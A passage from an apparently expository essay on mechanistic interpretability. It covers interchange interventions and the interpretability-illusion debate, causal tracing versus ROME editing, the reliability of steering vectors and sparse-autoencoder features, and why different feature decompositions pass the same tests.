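| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| u alone | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| d alone | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | +1 |

The reverse patch, from a favourable review into an unfavourable one, works just as well, so this direction has an interchange accuracy of 100%. Yet replacing the component's entire activation doesn't change the output. The direction combines a number that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output with a number that can affect the output but doesn't vary with the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first part causally disconnected, the second dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

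They looked for it in GPT-2 small, on the name task, where the model must choose the name that occurs only once. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP layer, which processes each word position separately, sits between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. It computes 3,072 numbers and then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

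Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the direction in this layer that best carried the position of the names. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders, using names and sentence patterns that did not appear in training.

| What they patched | Average fall in the logit difference | Answers that flipped |
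|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, as in the example with two numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Every part of the residual stream is read by some later component, so the second check there removed the part that the name movers can't read.

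The MLP layer might instead contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel, in which case patching one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this, but they consider it unlikely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so its existence is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. They also argue that such directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part.

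### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. They repeated the experiment and got similar numbers, with an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They think 4% means that the search found nothing, so there was no illusion to explain. They also distrust the fall in logit difference as a measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and patching lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's answer doesn't change.

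That criticism of the measure is fair, but interchange accuracy has the opposite weakness. When Wu and colleagues looked for name position in single attention heads of the same layer, every head scored 0%, while their combined output scored about 48%. The heads evidently carried the information together, although none could flip an answer alone. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component carries no information, and a component that shifts the preference by almost half needs explaining.

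Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects directions that are clearly genuine. Their example is a toy network in which an input x produces the activations (x, 0, x) and the output is the third number plus twice the second. The third number alone carries x to the output. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives an output of 5, but after removing the disconnected part they got only 1.8. However, they hadn't rescaled the remaining direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With that correction, the output is 5 again and the genuine direction passes. An illusory direction that combines the first two numbers also passes, because in a network with a single output, removing the disconnected part leaves both directions on the same line. The toy network therefore reveals a limit of the test, though not the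 one they describe. The limit matters less in GPT-2 small, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs.

Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for facts, such as one that makes a larger model, GPT-2 XL, output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing here. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, it only had to produce the source's answer for that pair. It probably wouldn't work for any other fact, which a test on new pairs would have shown.

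Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and patching merely reveals this geometry. Whether the word is apt depends on what the researcher claims. Nobody disputes that moving the activation along the MLP direction changes the output, but the evidence is against the claim that GPT-2 uses this direction to carry name position when it runs normally. Even a high score would not have established that claim, since the direction in the film-review example scores 100%.

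### Mappings that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves that task. They assume that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that each layer has some activation that produces each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They also assume that the possible inputs can in principle be listed, as texts can.

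The proof uses the mapping as a lookup table. If each input produces a different activation, the table can assign to each activation the values of the algorithm's variables for that input. After a swap, the mapping must turn the new combination of values back into an activation. Some activation makes the network produce the answer that the algorithm predicts, so the table can list that one. The score will be 100%, even if the network has never computed anything like the algorithm.

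To test whether training could find such mappings in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible, non-linear ones. On a numerical version of the shapes task, the scores of linear mappings fell in the third layer of a small network, while non-linear mappings scored close to 100% in every layer. The non-linear mappings even scored over 80% on networks with random weights. For the name task, they used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger models had learned the task, but untrained models of every size could be matched to the algorithm perfectly.

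The results for untrained networks are experimental, because the theorem covers only networks that solve the task. The flexible mappings didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that stores the first item of the input and compares it later, all the mappings stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mappings were too small to extract the item.

Allowing only linear mappings is one way to make the test informative again. In the largest Pythia model, these came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, as they should in a test of what the model has learned. Linear mappings can miss information that is stored non-linearly, as it is in some small recurrent networks, but this may matter little for pretrained language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that there was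 then no known case of such a model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need more than one dimension. But even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping was doing part of the task.

Another restriction is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the flexible mapping scored poorly, as a lookup table would on names it doesn't contain. This restriction seems the more valuable one because it doesn't require the researcher to know in advance how the network stores information. But it doesn't prevent the subspace illusion, because the direction in the MLP layer kept its effect on new names. Researchers could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high there, the mapping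 can produce it without anything the network learned.

### Patched states that no input produces

The activation (0, −1) in the film-review example never occurs after a real review. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching very often creates such off-distribution states. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. If researchers try enough swaps, this will happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates they are swapping. In the paper's experiments, distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and a method based on average differences all produced activations measurably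 outside the natural range.

An unnatural state can be harmless if the directions in which it is unusual don't affect what the later layers compute. It can also be harmless if those layers depend only on whether a number is positive. Changing that number from 4 to 1 may create a combination with the other numbers that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't change the output. The unnatural state could still mislead someone studying the individual steps inside those layers, so Grant and colleagues argue that whether it does harm depends on the claim being made.

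Patching does more harm when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. In one example, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to two class B activations, and the network then assigns both to class A. One gets a positive score through the first unit, which also responds to some natural class A inputs. The other gets it only through the third unit. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count both as successes, but the second is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

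The damage may also appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network receives another signal. When that signal is below 0.75, the patched activation still leads to class A. When it is between 0.75 and 1, the patched activation leads to an unrelated class C, although a signal that weak would not produce class C on natural inputs. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would consider the patch a success.

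These are failures of modularity, the assumption that setting one variable leaves the other causal relations unchanged. The tests of latent factors in people also needed this assumption. It holds for the network's arithmetic, because patching doesn't change any weights. It can fail for the variables of the proposed algorithm, because a patched value may affect the output through units that the natural values never activate. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components can also hide the effect of patching the right direction, as they can with ablation.

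Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural states while training the mapping. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the values the patched one is supposed to have. Training then penalises the patched activation's distance from this average, as well as wrong answers. In the film-review example, the average for unfavourable reviews is (−1, 0). Patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which is √2 away, while patching u alone gives exactly (−1, 0). A strong enough penalty would therefore lead the search to u. Patching u doesn't change the output, so the score would collapse, and the researcher would learn that the model's verdict doesn't pass through this component.

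In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version using only the penalty reduced a measure of divergence from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Its mappings also worked better on classes outside the training set. This is good evidence that the penalty is practical. But Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it penalizes harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

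### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the place where patching shows a model stores a fact is not necessarily the best place to change it. ROME, a method for editing facts, edits layers chosen partly on the assumption that the two places are the same.

Causal tracing is a form of patching that locates facts by starting from a damaged input. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most presumably carry the most information about the fact.

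Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

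Part of the reason could be that ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they edited the model's response to the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

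Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, but an edit elsewhere may override that information. The work on illusory directions suggests how this could happen. ROME changes the output weights of one MLP layer, and Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, its edits are nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction in the edited layer. When they removed the part of this direction that has no effect on the layer's output under its original weights, the intervention's score dropped below 0.001 in every case. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. The edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but its success is poor evidence of where the original fact was.

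## Pushing a component up or down to steer the output

To steer a network, a researcher adds a multiple of one direction to its activations while it runs. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the direction, the later layers receive

h + αv

where α is the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. Unlike in patching, the researcher can choose any value, including values that no input produces.

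Many directions are differences between average activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses honesty as an example. The researcher runs the prompt "Is the sky often blue?" through the model twice, once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", and subtracts the second activation from the first. The direction is the average of these differences over many questions.

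Other directions come from sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries each have a direction d. Here researchers often set a feature to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use, the researcher computes all the feature values, changes one of them from z to α, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

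new activation = h + (α − z)d

If the feature's value is 2 and the researcher sets it to 10, the activation moves by 8d. Setting the feature's value to zero is an ablation.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

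Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the concept is reliably present when such a feature is active and, separately, that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a public demonstration of the second claim. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

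Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise, but it made the model bring up the bridge in reply to most questions, relevant or not. The demonstration showed that turning up the feature was enough to make the model write about the bridge, but not that the model relies on the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco. Testing that would require ablating the feature on such questions, and even then other features might make up for the loss.

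### Why a handle need not be a variable the network uses

If steering along a direction changes the output as intended, that direction is a cause of the output by Woodward's standard, at least for the inputs and strengths tested. But the network's activations may never vary along that direction without intervention.

For a small push, the later layers respond roughly in proportion:

change in preference for "great" ≈ α(g · v)

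where g records how strongly the preference responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Unless g · v happens to be zero, either v or its opposite will raise the preference. Nothing in the formula depends on which activations occur when the network reads real reviews.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the preference for "great" is a + b. After a favourable review a is +1, after an unfavourable one it is −1, and b is always 0. The researcher starts from a favourable review:

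| Intervention | Preference if applied to a | Preference if applied to b |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Patch in the value from an unfavourable review | −1 | +1 |
| Steer by −2 | −1 | −1 |

Steering can't distinguish a from b, although only a carries sentiment. Patching can, because b has the same value after every review, so patching it changes nothing. The illusory directions that Makelov and colleagues found could produce misleading patching results only by combining a number like b with one that varies, whereas b alone is enough to produce a misleading steering result.

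### Variation from one input to the next

Many directions that steer well on average push some inputs the wrong way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that these "anti-steerable" inputs made up almost half of the total in many of its datasets. Some of the variation between inputs came from a bias towards particular answers, such as "Yes" over "No", even though the examples used to find the directions were balanced. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), behaviours hard to steer in a Llama model tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model too, which suggests the problem lies mostly in the behaviour or its dataset.

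Braun and colleagues tested steering in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a direction from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring how far steering moved the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of the individual answers moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others, and at 50%, knowing that the direction was pushed up would not help predict which way a given answer moved.

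Steering worked best for behaviours where the individual differences, before averaging, pointed in similar directions. This makes sense, because the average of scattered differences may describe hardly any of the examples that went into it. However, the finding comes from one older model and from multiple-choice questions.

Researchers construct steering directions to move the model from not showing a behaviour to showing it, but often apply them to every test input, including those on which the model already shows it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that steering can fail on these inputs and that applying it more selectively can improve results considerably. A direction may therefore look like a reliable control on one set of test inputs and an unreliable one on another, even though the network is the same.

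### Steering against prompting

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whole replies. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while the researcher steers it towards a concept, such as baseball. Another language model then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

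3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A reply that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall. A fluent reply that is all about baseball but isn't a poem scores 2, 0 and 2, so it gets zero overall. The Golden Gate model would often have done badly on this measure.

On AxBench, prompting the model to include a concept worked much better than steering with sparse-autoencoder features, which also did worse than a set of simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated the features because it took their labels from a public database and used the same rule to set one strength for all of them. They instead looked for features that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and chose the strength for each feature separately. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the features they selected using several forums did about as well as LoRA,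 a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but still worse than prompting.

Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. But simpler concepts can't explain all of it, because the gap between steering and prompting almost closed on the score for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen had screened the features partly by a measure of their effect on the output, but surprisingly, dropping this screen made only a modest difference. Features chosen because they were active on a topic mostly steered the output towards that topic. This is good evidence that such features exist, but weaker evidence about the typical feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches per forum from dictionaries with about 131,000 entries.

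A low score on AxBench is also poor evidence that a network doesn't use a feature. Training has made the model good at following prompts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage". A feature could play a real part in the computation and still steer the output poorly when someone forces it to one value at every token.

### What happens at high strength

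A label that seems right for a feature at one steering strength can fail at another. If a direction controlled one quantity, pushing harder should produce more of the same effect until the text breaks down, but *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature that behaved differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the feature was most active where the model explained that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. With 1,000 units of the direction added, none did. At 500 units the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. In a cleaner example from Gemma 2 2B, pushing a feature down by 200 replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

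These pushes are large. At the steered layer of the Qwen model, activations have an average length of about 1,577 while the model reads the prompt and about 840 while it writes, so a push of 1,000 is longer than the typical activation it changes during writing. Damage can also be hard to detect. The usual automatic checks, which look for loops and unusual output lengths, detected no breakdown in some conditions where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

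Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also pushed three features down together. Subtracting 500 units of any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting 500 units of all three filled these texts with placeholder words. The combined push was about 955 units long, and its size alone might have caused this, so they also tried pushes of similar size in random directions. The placeholder pattern appeared in 7 of 72 texts with the three features and in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the direction mattered.

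They conclude that the three features are "individually substitutable but jointly necessary" for writing such texts. The substitutability resembles that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The experiment does not establish joint necessity, because subtracting a large fixed amount can push a feature far below zero, a value it never takes on its own. Setting all three to zero would be a fairer test of whether the model needs them.

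### Different directions with the same effect

In the example with two numbers, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet steering along either has the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that real networks have infinitely many equivalent directions. Let J be the table of how much each output score responds to a small change in each number of the activation. A small push changes the scores by αJv. If there is a direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

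J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of v₀.

The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for J to exist, that J is not zero everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that the push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It also requires a direction v₀ that doesn't affect the later layers' output, and the other assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. Because J changes between prompts, the same v₀ must meet this requirement on every prompt.

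Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that there are many such directions because activations vary appreciably along only a few. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they counted 59 out of 4,096. But later layers may still be affected by a direction along which activations don't vary. The number b above never varies, yet steering it works. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not proved that the two kinds of direction are the same.

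The experiments steered two models for five traits, including formality and sentiment, and used classifiers to score the replies. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, but this could simply be because a vector of length 1 is a small addition. A more informative test used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector and compared the scores for every possible next token. Adding them moved these scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector had, so the outputs were far from identical.

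Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the added direction still changed the scores less than swapping the steering vector for a random one of the same length, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry alone predicts much of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing a vector of length L with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by √2 × L. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the network responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 are no evidence that it ignores some directions, though Llama's ratios of 0.47 to 0.68 might be.

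These experiments therefore give little support to the strict claim that many directions produce identical outputs. There is better evidence for the looser claim that quite different directions can change a behaviour by similar amounts. Braun and colleagues computed directions from the same questions with seven styles of prompt. The cosines between the directions ranged from 0.07, almost a right angle, to 0.86, but no style clearly steered better than the others. So the fact that a direction can steer honesty is a poor reason to call it *the* honesty direction.

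### When several features share a job

Steering has an advantage over ablation when several features carry the same information. Suppose three features each contribute 1 to an assistant-like style, and the style appears whenever the total is above 1.5. Ablating one feature leaves a total of 2, so the style remains and the feature looks irrelevant. But in a text where all three are at zero, pushing any one of them up by 2 produces the style.

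In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents who is speaking: the default assistant, an assigned persona such as a janitor or a talking dog, or a character in a story. They chose steering because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour that they already knew it was tied to. They suggest this is because autoencoders often split one feature into several entries, and because the model can recover the same information from other tokens.

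They therefore pushed each feature up and down by twice its peak activation. With 12 prompts and three replies per prompt in each direction, this gave 72 replies per feature. A language model compared these with unsteered replies and described any consistent change. Its decisions about whether a reply showed the effect matched a human annotator's about 92% of the time. The replies were divided by speaker type and direction of push into six groups of 12. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 10 replies showed the effect in each of two or more groups.

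Pushing features both up and down revealed an opposition that pushing in only one direction would have missed. Of 92 features that made text more literary when pushed up, 11 brought back the assistant's manner when pushed down. When one of these was turned down, the replies read like an assistant attempting a story, often with an introductory remark. The same feature was active in every story sample but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples. The network itself therefore varies the feature between these settings, which steering alone could not show.

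Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers. At the earliest layer, 72% passed the same consistency requirement, as did 60% and 40% at the later two, so a consistent effect is not good evidence that a feature is special. The kind of effect is more informative. At the earliest layer, a quarter of the selected features made text more literary, but none of the random directions did. Across the three layers, none of the 86 random directions that passed brought out the assistant's traits or identity. If they did so as often as the selected features, we would expect three or four, and the chance of finding none would be about 3%. Most of that evidence comes from the earliest layer, because such features were very rare at the other two.

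Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering puts the network into off-distribution states and that their choice of strength was a convention. They therefore interpret the direction and consistency of an effect, but not how it depends on strength. Given how the disclaimers disappeared in Qwen, some of their features might behave differently under a weaker push. For the 11 literary features, they did try pushes of a quarter and a half of the typical peak, and measured how far the activations moved between the assistant's average and the personas'. At the layer where each feature had its largest effect, the difference between pushing up and pushing down exceeded what they expected from random features by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations, which is impressive for some features but not for others.

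Their data were also synthetic, in English and mostly emotional, with four personas and short replies. They warn against assuming that the features which seem to switch the model into an immersed, story-like mode are necessary or sufficient for that mode, or that they are its only components.

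## Why different decompositions can pass the same tests

Gould rejected g, the general factor of intelligence, partly because another analyst could rotate the axes and describe the correlations equally well without a general factor. Intervening on a neural network's features does not solve this problem, because a researcher can also change a rotated feature and see what happens.

### Rotated features are open to intervention too

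Suppose a layer's activation h is a combination of features, h = Wz, where z lists the feature values and each column of W is one feature's direction. Let R be any invertible matrix, which means a way of mixing the feature values that someone could undo. Rotations are one example. Since R⁻¹R changes nothing,

h = Wz = (WR⁻¹)(Rz)

Suppose an activation equals Wz, where z holds the feature values and the columns of W are their directions. For any invertible matrix R, the values Rz, with the columns of WR⁻¹ as their directions, describe the same activation. Adding δ to the new values moves the activation by WR⁻¹δ, and so does adding R⁻¹δ to the old ones. Every edit in one description therefore matches an edit in the other that has the same effect on the output. The descriptions differ only in which edits count as changing a single feature.

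For example, take an activation with two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Someone else might describe it by the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. To raise s by 1 without changing d, a researcher raises both h₁ and h₂ by ½. Which pair of features looks better depends on the outputs:

| Change | Effect if the outputs are h₁ and h₂ | Effect if the outputs are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise h₁ by 1, keep h₂ | +1 and 0 | +1 and +1 |
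| Raise h₂ by 1, keep h₁ | 0 and +1 | +1 and −1 |
| Raise s by 1, keep d | +½ and +½ | +1 and 0 |
| Raise d by 1, keep s | +½ and −½ | 0 and +1 |

If the outputs are h₁ and h₂, each original feature controls one output, while s and d each change both. If the outputs are their sum and difference, the reverse is true. The activation and the available interventions are the same in both cases, so interventions can rank decompositions only relative to chosen outputs and a standard such as specificity. A different standard could change the ranking. For example, someone who wanted a single control that raised both h₁ and h₂ would prefer s even in the first case.

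Spirtes makes the same point about causes in general in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Someone could describe two particles by their positions, p₁ and p₂, or by C = 2p₁ + p₂ and D = p₁ + 2p₂. If the particles are at 2 and 3, moving only the first one to 0 changes both C (from 7 to 3) and D (from 8 to 6). Then lowering C to 0 while keeping D at 6 would mean moving both particles, to −2 and 4.

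Spirtes accepts that the positions seem to be the right variables here. The particles are in different places, and nothing could reliably change C alone without a faster-than-light signal between them. But many variables in psychology and economics don't occupy separate places, and neither do features that share the same few thousand numbers in a network. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear causal models in general.

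Doctors once measured total cholesterol, which adds together a kind that causes heart attacks (LDL) and a kind that prevents them (HDL). Suppose the risk depends on LDL minus HDL. One drug lowers LDL by 20, and another lowers both kinds by 10. Both drugs lower total cholesterol by 20, but only the first reduces the risk. Spirtes warns that randomised trials have this problem too, because people often don't know which variable a treatment manipulates. The online essay *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* suggests that total cholesterol might still be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total.

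### What else can favour a basis

The algebra above describes one layer, and the next layer may treat some directions specially. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If such units act on h₁ and h₂ separately, h₁ has an effect only when it is above zero, whatever h₂ is. In terms of the sum s and the difference d, the thresholds are s = −d and s = d, so they change with d. The original pair gives a simpler account because of the network's own arithmetic, not the researcher's choice of output. But many later components take the same activations as input, each with its own weights, and a unit that acts on h₁ + h₂ would be simpler to describe using s. Nonlinear units can therefore single out the directions they act on without settling which description is best for the whole layer.

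Sparsity is another possible standard. Suppose the only activations that occur are like (3, 0) and (0, 2), where just one of the original features is non-zero. Both s and d are non-zero for every such activation, so h₁ and h₂ are the better features by sparsity. If the outputs are the sum and the difference, s and d are better by specificity. The results differ because sparsity depends on which activations occur, while specificity depends on what later layers do with them.

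Under the right conditions, sparsity removes the freedom to rotate. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem about dictionaries in which every activation uses at most k features. It assumes that no two different combinations of k or fewer features add up to the same activation. If two such dictionaries perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. For a dictionary of m features, the theorem's set contains

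k × (number of ways to choose k features from m)²

examples. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800. With 16,384 features and k = 64, which is modest by current standards, the number has more than 350 digits.

Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a toy problem with 16 known features, Song and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest feature values, on 50,000 examples. The average cosine similarity between its features and the true ones was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. The true features of a language model's activations are unknown, so there they could only compare separately trained TopK dictionaries with each other, which matched at about 0.80.

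One might also choose the simpler decomposition, but which one is simpler again depends on what one wants to explain. In the table above, h₁ and h₂ give the simpler pattern of effects for one pair of outputs, and s and d do for the other.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass standard tests in networks small enough to search. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1.

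One study ran every possible sub-network of a network trained on XOR, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543. The study also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry their intermediate steps. Both algorithms could be placed in the network so that they correctly predicted the result of every swap of activations between inputs (an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%), and there were 159 such placements in total.

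The 45,543 labelled circuits are easier to dismiss than the 85 circuits and the 159 placements, because the labels only had to fit the activations and did not have to pass any swap tests. In a similar network, two neurons in the first layer acted as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). NOR can't be 1 while NAND is 0. A later neuron that read both could therefore be labelled either OR or a copy of NAND, since these differ only for that impossible combination. A researcher could create the combination by patching the two neurons from different inputs, but the network never reaches that state when it computes XOR. The two labels agree about every state it does reach, so they hardly seem to be rival explanations.

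As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

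These results show that passing such tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but they are much weaker evidence about how many explanations a large language model has. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an interchange test covers only 16 pairs. A test on a language model can use thousands of prompts, which gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail. But a larger model also contains far more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network for distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why, which seems fair.

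### Features that split and combine

In language models, a researcher can get different features by changing the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already there. The larger dictionaries did contain new information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

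Larger dictionaries also contain new combinations of features from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information. Ablation might not show that either dictionary is wrong, because the predictions of both could be true of the same network. Removing "blue" should make the model lose the colour of every blue shape, whereas removing "blue square" should make it lose both the colour and the shape, but only for blue squares.

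Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the larger dictionary isn't just a list of combinations.

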